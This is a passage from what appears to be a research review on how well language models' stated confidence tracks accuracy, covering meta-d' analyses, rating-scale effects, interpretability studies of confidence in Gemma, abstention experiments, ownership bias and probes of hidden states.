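| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
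| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every ratio was below 1, so all three models' ratings fell short of the ideal. GPT-5's AUROC varied from 0.73 to 0.87 across tasks, while its ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87. The two measures can also rank results differently. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing. Servajean and Servajean attribute such conflicts to differences in $d'$ and prefer the ratio whenever a task allows it.

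Coarse ratings also explain part of the gap. On the missing-word task, Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-$d'$ of 0.86 and finely graded ratings would have an AUROC of about 0.64, but Mistral's was 0.55. Its ratings on this task would therefore barely help a user decide which answers to check, even though its ratio was 0.69, because the ratio describes the evidence that seems to lie behind the ratings rather than the ratings themselves.

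The ratios may also be too high. Ordinary sentences vary in difficulty, since some reviews are plainly positive and others are mixed. Rahnev and Fleming found that such variation inflates the ratio.

A second experiment replaced the ratings with a warning that one of the two answers carried a high risk. When GPT-5 classified sentences as positive or negative, its criterion was −0.63 with a warning about one answer and 0.93 with a warning about the other, so it gave the risky answer less often. Switching to the safer answer at random would have lowered $d'$, but $d'$ changed clearly in only 4 of 27 comparisons across all the models and tasks. The models must therefore have switched mostly where the evidence was weak, which requires some internal signal of uncertainty even when nobody asks for a rating.

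Neither experiment included people. Steyvers and Peters report that models and people show similar sensitivity when given the same task, and both tend to be overconfident. Liu and colleagues describe studies in which commercial models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's did, for example when predicting American football games. They caution that these studies often used fewer than 50 examples.

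### How the rating scale changes the result

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested how much stated confidence depends on the scale a model has to use. They gave six models exam questions, school arithmetic and questions that invite common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 wrote "95" for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right.

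Dai and Wang then changed the number of steps, adding a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. These are the ratios of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ that they report for three of the models, with the average for all seven:

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
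| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

All seven models had their highest ratio on the 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang contrast this with research on people, who do best with five to seven categories. For GPT-5.2, the 0–20 scale kept its advantage over the 0–100 scale at higher temperatures and with reworded prompts.

The ratios are hard to interpret, because the tasks are multiple-choice questions and free numerical answers, not choices between two fixed categories. Dai and Wang calculate $d'$ from confidence and correctness, the approach Cacioli rejects. To calculate meta-$d'$, they take the share of right answers rated above a cutoff and the share of wrong answers rated above it, apply $z$ to each, and subtract the second result from the first. Fleming and Lau call this quantity type 2 $d'$ and advise against it because it changes with the overall level of confidence.

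The published numbers fit that formula better than true meta-$d'$. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two equally wide normal distributions whose centers are $d$ standard deviations apart, then, as Li and Steyvers show,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GPT-5.2's reported meta-$d'$ of 1.84 on the 0–100 scale would give an AUROC of 0.90, close to the 0.88 that Dai and Wang report. An ideal, unbiased observer in a two-choice task with a meta-$d'$ of 1.84 would reach only about 0.78.

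The choice of cutoff may also explain some of the difference between scales. Dai and Wang convert all ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and count those above 0.9 or 0.95 as high. On the 0–10 scale, only a 10 exceeds 0.9, while on the 0–20 scale both 19 and 20 do. The 0–20 scale also lowered ECE, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is better evidence in its favor. This supports using it for calibration, but comparing AUROC across scales would be a sounder test of sensitivity.

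Tests with unusual rating scales suggest that stated confidence depends heavily on which numbers models habitually write. On a scale from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty), a model that was half sure should have written 80, but ratings stayed near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3.1% of the available range. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, 21% of that model's ratings were clearly outside it, and more than half of every model's ratings were still multiples of five. If the models were converting an internal probability to the requested scale, their ratings should have shifted with the endpoints.

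### Sorting answers by the difficulty of the question

A high AUROC does not show that stated confidence comes from the model's internal confidence. A model could state high confidence on questions that look easy and low confidence on those with rare names or long calculations. As with the clear and blank images, this alone could produce an AUROC of 0.83. Another model that saw only the questions could do the same.

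One way to rule out the effect of question difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Kim and Kang's experiment with supplied answers comes close to this. When they paired a correct answer with another model's wrong answer, stated confidence separated the two with the equivalent of an AUROC of only 0.55, compared with an average of 0.70 for the models' own answers across different questions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models had not written the supplied answers and mostly didn't know the correct ones. But it suggests that much of the 0.70 may come from telling easy questions from hard ones.

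Stated and internal confidence can be positively correlated without being directly linked. Suppose half the answers are right, each signal has an AUROC of 0.70, and the two are related only in that both tend to be higher for right answers. If the signals are normally distributed, their correlation would still be about 0.12, close to the average of 0.135 that Zhang and colleagues measured. To show a closer connection, a study would have to find a correlation among the right answers alone and among the wrong answers alone, preferably on questions of similar difficulty.

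A low AUROC does not show that the model is misreporting. Even if Gemma-2 and the Llama base model had both stated their token probabilities exactly, their AUROCs on TriviaQA would have been 0.76 and 0.85, respectively. Comparing the AUROCs of stated confidence and token probability is more informative. If stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better, it must draw on something that token probability leaves out.

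## How a stated confidence is produced and what it reports

Stated confidence correlates only loosely with token probability, so it probably draws on something else as well. Research on how people and animals make decisions offers two accounts of where stated confidence comes from, and they lead to different predictions.

On the first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that determined the choice. Someone judging which of two lights is brighter picks the one with more evidence in its favor, and feels more confident the stronger that evidence is. In a language model, the signal would be the token probabilities. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 would put that 0.70 into words, perhaps with some distortion. On the second-order account, a separate process judges the answer after the model gives it, using information that only partly overlaps with what produced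 the answer.

Whether stated confidence repeats the model's internal probabilities or comes from a separate evaluation matters most for errors. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer. If its confidence only repeats the probabilities, that answer can get a low rating, but no other answer can get a higher one. A separate evaluation could rate another answer higher, much as people notice a slip of the tongue just after making it.

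### Confidence before anyone asks for it

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for this process inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model first answered trivia questions and got 77% right. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt and, after the answer, asked the model to rate it without any reasoning, using one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

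The experiments compare the hidden states at two positions in this prompt, the line break right after the answer and the colon at the end, where the model produces the label. A hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the one at the line break contains nothing about the later request for a rating. Changing it should act like raising or lowering the model's confidence if the model works out its confidence as soon as the answer is complete, but not if it does so only on request.

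Steering tests this by adding a vector to a hidden state and watching how the output changes. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated highest, did the same for 25 it had rated lowest, and subtracted the second average from the first. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the colon just before the answer, where the hidden state produces the answer's first token.

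Patching corrupts a model's input and then restores the original internal state at one point. The researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the answer's content from Gemma's input. For 200 answers that had received high ratings, the ratings fell to the lowest label. Restoring only the original state at the line break in layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token brought back none. In a related test, replacing the line break's state with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

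These results could also arise if the line break merely held a copy of the answer. To check this, the researchers moved the line break's hidden state from one question to another of similar length. A state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-rated one. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect, even though they also brought in content from another question. The state must therefore carry information that helps set the rating and still works with a different question and answer.

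Attention is the mechanism by which one token's state takes in information from earlier tokens. Using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, Kumaran and colleagues blocked particular connections in 12 layers at a time:

| Connection blocked | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to line break | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Line break to final colon | about 21% | 30–36 |
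| Question and answer to final colon | about 10% | no more than the control |
| Control: token after the line break to final colon | about 10% | |

The order of the layers suggests that the model gathers information from the answer at the line break and retrieves it later at the final colon. The model doesn't seem to draw directly on the question and answer at the final colon, since blocking the colon's access to them had no more effect than the control.

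The line break isn't the only route, however. With the longer ten-label prompt, preventing all later tokens from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings. Letting only the line break read it reduced this to 40%. Preventing later tokens from reading the line break changed 20%. If all the information passed through the line break, restoring its access to the answer would have reversed nearly all the changes, and blocking the line break would have changed as many ratings as blocking the answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the dominant pathway but not the only one, though their figures show more clearly that it is important than that it is dominant.

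Most of the pattern held for a scale from 0 to 100, for mathematics and exam questions, and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swaps again worked at the line break, but replacing the line break's state with an average had no more effect than the control. The end of the reasoning text held similar information, which the model could apparently use at the final colon instead.

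The paper concludes that models compute confidence automatically while they generate an answer, but its experiments only show this happening when a model reads an answer that the prompt describes as its own. Reading and generating an answer produce the same hidden states if all the text is identical. In these experiments it wasn't, because Gemma had originally written its answers in response to a different prompt, which included the rating instructions from the start.

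### What the stored state adds to token probability

Kumaran and colleagues next measured how well different quantities predict the rating. They used $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that a regression accounts for on questions it was not fitted to. From each answer's token probabilities they took six summaries: the average, lowest, highest and variance of the logarithms, and the values for the first and last tokens. All six together accounted for 10% of the variation. They then added the hidden state at the line break and calculated the improvement:

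$$R^2_{\text{added}} = R^2_{\text{state and probabilities}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}$$

At layer 40, the stored state accounted for a further 38% of the variation. For comparison, Gemma's ratings of the same answers under the earlier prompt accounted for 40%.

The 10% is stronger evidence against the first-order account than the 38%. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and this one feeds into the rating, so it should predict the rating whatever it represents. The exact share also depends on the regression. Another analysis with a different setting found that the state at the line break accounted for about 75% of the variation, and the state at the colon before the answer for about 20%. The 20% suggests that the question alone, for example an obscure name in it, doesn't determine most of the rating.

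A broader first-order account could still be correct despite the low correlation with token probabilities. None of the six summaries adds up probability over different wordings of an answer, so a rating that reflected the model's total probability for one meaning could correlate weakly with all of them. Comparing the ratings with semantic entropy or sampling agreement would test this, but the paper's regressions use only token probabilities. Steering at the colon before the answer also failed, but this is limited evidence against the account because that position determines only the answer's first token.

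Kumaran and colleagues interpret the stored state as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Whatever the stated ratings add to token probability, they predicted correctness less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

### Answer, rate, then commit or abstain

Kumaran proposes in the June 2026 paper that the addition concerns what the model will do with its answer. The experiment adapts a method used with rats. A rat smells a mixture of two odors and chooses left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a possible reward or gives up and starts another trial. Rats tend to wait longer when they are more confident, so the waiting time indicates confidence without a verbal report.

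In the version for language models, the model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates its confidence. In a third request, the model sees its answer again and chooses whether to give it to a user or abstain. It doesn't learn about this choice until after the rating. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B each took two multiple-choice tests without step-by-step reasoning. One test covered obscure facts, and the other had harder questions, mostly in science and mathematics. Across the eight combinations of model and test, abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%. Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

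For each confidence signal, Kumaran calculated how much better it predicted the decision than the truth:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The comparison signal is the calibrated probability, meaning the chosen option's probability after rescaling to match accuracy.

| Signal | Median gap | Range of gaps | Median gap, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
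| Ten labels | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated option probability | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.01 |

The standard prompt for deciding whether to answer or abstain included an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions had no correct option. The neutral prompt omitted both, which cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions from 72% to 35% but barely changed the gaps between how well stated confidence predicted abstention and how well it predicted correctness. In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, stated confidence also predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median gap of 0.16, across four tests that included some expert-level questions.

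Some of the gap may arise because rating an answer and deciding whether to release it are similar tasks. Both requests show the model its finished answer and ask for a judgement, whereas the option probability is measured as the model answers. P(True) would be a useful control because it is a probability but also comes from showing the model its finished answer.

### A noisy estimate and a threshold

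The gap could have a simpler explanation. Suppose stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and the model abstains whenever the estimate is below 0.75. Stated confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, because it determines the decision, but the noise limits how well it predicts correctness.

To test this explanation, Kumaran removes from each stated confidence $y_i$ the part that the calibrated probability $x_i$ can predict, leaving a residual:

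$$e_i = y_i - (a + b x_i)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from a separate regression for each combination of model and test. The calibrated probability is used as a proxy for the evidence that the answer is true because, in these models, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of truth, the residual is measurement noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also contains a tendency to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

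The results are consistent with stated confidence partly reflecting a tendency to commit to an answer. For the ten-label ratings, the residual (the part of stated confidence that the calibrated probability could not predict) predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is about chance. When Kumaran instead removed from the calibrated probability whatever stated confidence could predict, the remainder still had median AUROCs of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. The option probability therefore contains information about correctness that the ratings leave out, while the ratings add little or none.

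This does not rule out the simpler explanation, because the result we should expect from a noisy estimate depends on where the noise enters. If noise affects only the rating the model writes down, the residual should predict nothing. But if the model applies its threshold to the noisy estimate itself, the noise helps determine whether the model abstains, so the residual must predict abstention.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the calibrated probability reflects a normally distributed signal that predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70. Stated confidence is the same signal plus random error, with a standard deviation equal to the signal's among right answers. The model abstains on the half of its answers with the lowest stated confidence. Stated confidence then has an AUROC of 0.64 for correctness and 1 for abstention,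 while the residual has 0.50 for correctness and 0.82 for abstention. Kumaran attributes this pattern to a separate tendency to commit, but the model in this example produces it without such a tendency.

The error in such a model can be stable across requests. The four models that answered without reasoning always gave their most probable output, so the error would have to be a consistent misjudgement of a particular answer that affects both the rating and the decision, such as a mistaken belief that the answer is right.

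In some combinations the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, to as low as 0.40, so the residual tended to be lower for right answers. Kumaran reasonably takes this as evidence that the residual carries no further information about truth. Stated confidence itself still tended to be higher for right answers, with an AUROC above 0.5 in every combination. Subtraction can cause this reversal when stated confidence and the calibrated probability share something other than truth, because removing the shared part also subtracts evidence of truth that only the calibrated probability contained.

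The analysis therefore shows that stated confidence and the later decision share a factor that is missing from the option probability and doesn't help to identify right answers. This factor could be a disposition to commit or a poor estimate of correctness, and the analysis can't distinguish between the two.

### Whether internal confidence drives the decision

Kumaran also looked for the shared signal in the hidden states of Gemma 4. A probe on the state just after the answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the AUROC for abstention was 0.68, so most of the signal appeared only after the options and the model's answer. The first probe's scores split the answers into two fairly distinct groups. The smaller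 group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 abstained.

An internal state can predict a decision without causing it, so Kumaran built a steering vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with a similar vector for the calibrated probability. Steering toward low confidence during the final decision made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already rarely abstained. The vector for the calibrated probability, with the shared part removed, also changed the abstention rate, so both kinds of confidence can influence the decision. Kumaran claims only that the written rating and the decision depend on a common internal state, not that the rating causes the decision.

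An earlier paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), studied this influence in more detail. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B first had to choose one of four answers to each of 1,000 factual questions. They later saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. GPT-4o answered 64% correctly when it had to choose. When it could abstain, it did so on 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the rest correctly.

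The researchers modeled the chance of abstaining from $c$, the calibrated probability of the original answer, and $d$, a score for how easy the question was:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_c c+\beta_d d)}}$$

For GPT-4o, a rise of 0.1 in $c$ lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when $c$ was about 0.77. The effect of $c$ was still about ten times as large as that of any other predictor when the analysis included measures of the question's topic and wording and of how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia.

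Stated confidence improved these predictions in all four models, even though it separated right from wrong answers less well than the calibrated probability did. The two signals correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran later examined the same pattern, in which the ratings contain something relevant to the decision but are no better at indicating whether an answer is correct.

The causal evidence comes from steering Gemma 3. Without steering, its abstention rate was 28.2%. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate was 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. As the model answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how readily the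 model abstained at a given level of confidence.

This experiment is weaker evidence about confidence than the size of the effect suggests. The researchers built the steering vector by contrasting questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining and questions where it wasn't, so the vector may represent a preference for abstaining as well as low confidence in the answer. Their measure of shifted confidence also includes the probability of the abstention option, which almost determines whether the model abstains. The vectors in the June experiment are less likely to include a preference for abstaining, because they came from hidden states and ratings produced before the model could abstain.

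In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o responded to the threshold but abstained much more than the instruction required. In the fitted model, it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46% when its answer had a calibrated probability of 0.80. Gemma 3 rarely abstained until the researchers used the most effective of 20 rewordings of the instruction. The models make some use of confidence in deciding whether to answer, but they don't apply it as a calibrated scale when told to.

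The same paper suggests that evaluation can begin before the model answers. At the last token before Gemma 3 answered, the hidden state accounted for 39% of the variation in its later ratings, compared with about 20% in the trivia experiment. The figure is probably higher because this test listed four possible answers, which the model could start comparing before it picked one. Choosing an answer and judging it are therefore less separate here than in open-ended questions.

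### The same answer from the model and from a user

If a separate process evaluates finished answers, it may use cues other than the answer's content. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The study used multiple-choice exam questions and six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

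| Measure of confidence | Average increase when the answer is the model's own | Increase for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| Seven labels, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.222 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% higher confidence is the largest average increase, measured in percentage points. The increase varied widely between models. With the labels, it was 0.461 for Qwen3 30B but only 0.025 for Llama 3.1 70B.

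An answer counted as the model's "own" if it appeared in the model's reply, even if the model had not chosen it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, so three of every four answers were wrong. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total averaged from 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's reply and from 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Moving answers to the user's message also improved calibration, but confidence was so far above what it should have been that almost anything that lowered it would have helped. The tests without listed options are more relevant to ordinary use. On an open-ended version of the exam questions, the average increase was still 0.165 for percentages and 0.196 for labels.

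The two prompts also differed in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from placement alone. The content of the answer was the same in both prompts, and only its apparent source changed.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that models treat having given an answer as evidence for it, as if they would have answered differently had they been unsure. This can be sensible, because an answer picked by a fairly accurate model is more likely to be right than an arbitrary option. But the inference fails when someone else has written the answer into the model's reply. People similarly tend to favor an option more after choosing it. If models simply deferred to users, they would instead be more confident in the user's answers, though how models react when a user disagrees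 with them is a separate question.

A strict first-order account does not easily explain these results, because the original choice among the options is the same in both conditions. An evaluation that takes authorship into account explains them easily. The results also suggest that prompt wording alone may have raised the ratings in the experiments by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues and by Kumaran, where the rating prompts describe the answer as one the model had provided.

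### Evaluation of quality or readiness to commit

Of the two descriptions of stated confidence, "evaluation of answer quality" concerns how the model arrives at its rating, and "readiness to commit" concerns what the rating predicts. They are compatible if the model forms a single internal assessment of its answer that then influences both the rating and the decision to give that answer. Kumaran's interpretation is close to this, and under it a subjective estimate of correctness can be inaccurate and still count as confidence.

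Models that answer without reasoning show little sign of evaluating their answers in the strong sense of catching errors that the probabilities miss. In all eight of Kumaran's combinations, the calibrated probability separated right from wrong answers better than either form of stated confidence. Stated confidence compares better in reasoning models, where the ratings beat the probabilities in four of seven cases, but the probability of the final answer is a poor measure for these models.

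Stated confidence carries some information about which answers are right, so a strong commitment reading, on which the rating isn't about correctness at all, also goes too far. A sincere but often mistaken estimate of correctness would also predict the model's choices better than it predicts which answers are right, just as a person's beliefs about a horse race predict their bets better than they predict the winner.

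One way to test whether a rating estimates correctness or expresses readiness to commit would be to tell the model, before asking for the rating, that a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty. This gives the model a reason to abstain more often but doesn't make its answer any less likely to be right. As abstentions rise, the rating should stay the same if it estimates correctness and fall if it expresses readiness to commit. Kumaran's cautious and neutral prompts changed how often models abstained, but the ratings had already been collected, so the prompts could not have affected them.

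## Whether hidden states hold confidence that the statement leaves out

A probe can predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. Like option probabilities, these predictions often separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. Several research groups conclude from this that models have information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence leaves out.

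The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true. The statements may rank the answers as well as the probe does but use the wrong scale, such as 95% where 70% would be right. The probe may rely on something other than an assessment of the answer, such as how hard the question looks. A researcher can also read information from a network that the network never uses.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

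In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) call the problem "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on competition mathematics, exam questions, trivia and common misconceptions. Their detailed measurements come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

The model answered each question 50 times, and its success rate was how often it was right. A probe was trained to predict this rate from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At layer 21, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. A second probe predicted stated confidence, using a prompt that told the model to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it.

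A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds the results, so its weights define a direction. The cosine measures how closely two directions $u$ and $v$ agree:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

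A near-zero cosine between two probes is weak evidence alone that they measure different things, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02. Perpendicular probes can also give similar outputs. If two numbers in the hidden state both rise on easy questions, one probe could use only the first and another only the second, and their outputs would still rise and fall together.

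An appendix addresses this problem by finding ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. The ten accuracy directions together accounted for at most 5.6% of the variation in stated confidence, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. Removing those directions left the stated-confidence probe with at least 96% of its predictive power. The two signals therefore seem weakly related, which fits the low correlations other researchers measured from outputs alone.

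Miao and Ungar also subtracted the average hidden state for problems with low accuracy from the average for problems with high accuracy, and did the same for low and high stated confidence. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine similarity between the two differences rose to +0.26 at layer 21. When it asked for a rating and a solution, the similarity was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Under that prompt, problems on which the model stated high confidence tended to have hidden states like those of problems it got wrong.

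They call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the effort of solving hard problems inflates the ratings. But the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore cannot have caused the reversal. The request for a solution or the different layout of the prompt is a more likely cause.

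### Steering statements toward the probe

To build a steering vector for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence on each problem under 11 conditions, ten of which included a note such as "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities". For each problem, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, and then averaged the differences over all problems. Both averages come from the same problem, so its difficulty cancels out. Adding the vector raised Mistral's average rating on the mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%.

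The full method chooses a steering strength for each question. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of success, and a curve measured on separate questions gives the strength that produces that rating on average. The researchers steer the model by this amount while it states its confidence, and it solves the problem in a separate run. These are the results on the mathematics problems, with each question's stated confidence averaged over 50 samples:

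| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Average distance from accuracy before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

ECE fell by a factor of between 3.4 and 10.6, although the paper gives the range as 4 to 7.

This is a large improvement, but it is poor evidence that the model had failed to use a signal in its own hidden states. The probe supplies the estimate, and the steering makes the model repeat it. The same vector would make the model state 30% confidence in any answer, even if a researcher had picked that number at random. Part of the gain may also come from lowering the ratings on all questions. Mistral's ECE of 0.351 was close to its average distance of 0.400, which suggests that its stated confidence was too high on most questions. Anyone who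 knew its average accuracy could have corrected much of that error without a probe.

### Better scale or better ranking

In forecasting, a probe can be better calibrated than stated confidence without being better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a reasoning model trained to predict news events, on 302 questions with ten forecasts each. They also tested two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The probes used hidden states from the prompt and the model's reasoning.

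| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe and the stated confidence ranked the forecasts about equally well and differed only in scale. Forecasts stated at about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44% of the time. Someone who knew these figures could replace 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%, and gain much of the probe's advantage without using the hidden states. The probe learned its scale from outcomes that the researchers supplied, so its calibration gives little reason to think that the model itself had the right scale. The result is therefore weak support for Sarfati and colleagues' description of overconfidence as "less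 a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

The GLM results are better evidence that the statements leave out information, because rescaling the statements would not raise their AUROC. Some of the reasoning that these probes read already contained a draft answer or a probability. Without those cases, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

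Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, also found that a probe of hidden states can be better calibrated than stated confidence, even after the stated confidence is rescaled. They used trivia questions to train a probe on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and to fit a curve that converts the model's stated confidence into a calibrated score. On new trivia questions, the expected calibration error was 0.013 for the converted scores and 0.015 for the probe. On three other sets of factual questions, where the model's accuracy was between 7% and 44% instead of 73%, the error averaged 0.274 for the converted scores and 0.056 for the probe. The hidden states therefore reflected the drop in accuracy much better than the stated confidence did.

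### Recognizing hard questions and recognizing wrong answers

This probe mostly detected whether the model could answer the question at all. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.65, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as picking the most common one.

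Much of a question's difficulty is predictable from its wording. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes, which predict whether a model's answers will vary, with a classifier whose only input was which words the question contained. Across 11 combinations of model and factual dataset, the word classifier had an average AUROC of 0.81, and the probes averaged 0.88 at their best layers. At the first layer where the probes became informative, they did not outperform the word classifier in nine of the 11 combinations.

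*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer gap when comparing answers to the same question. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and paired right answers with wrong ones. It measures a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a given scoring method scores the right answer higher. Knowledge counts as hidden when this share is larger for a method based on hidden states than for every method based on output probabilities.

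By this definition, a probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best of three probability scores, one of which was P(True). The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

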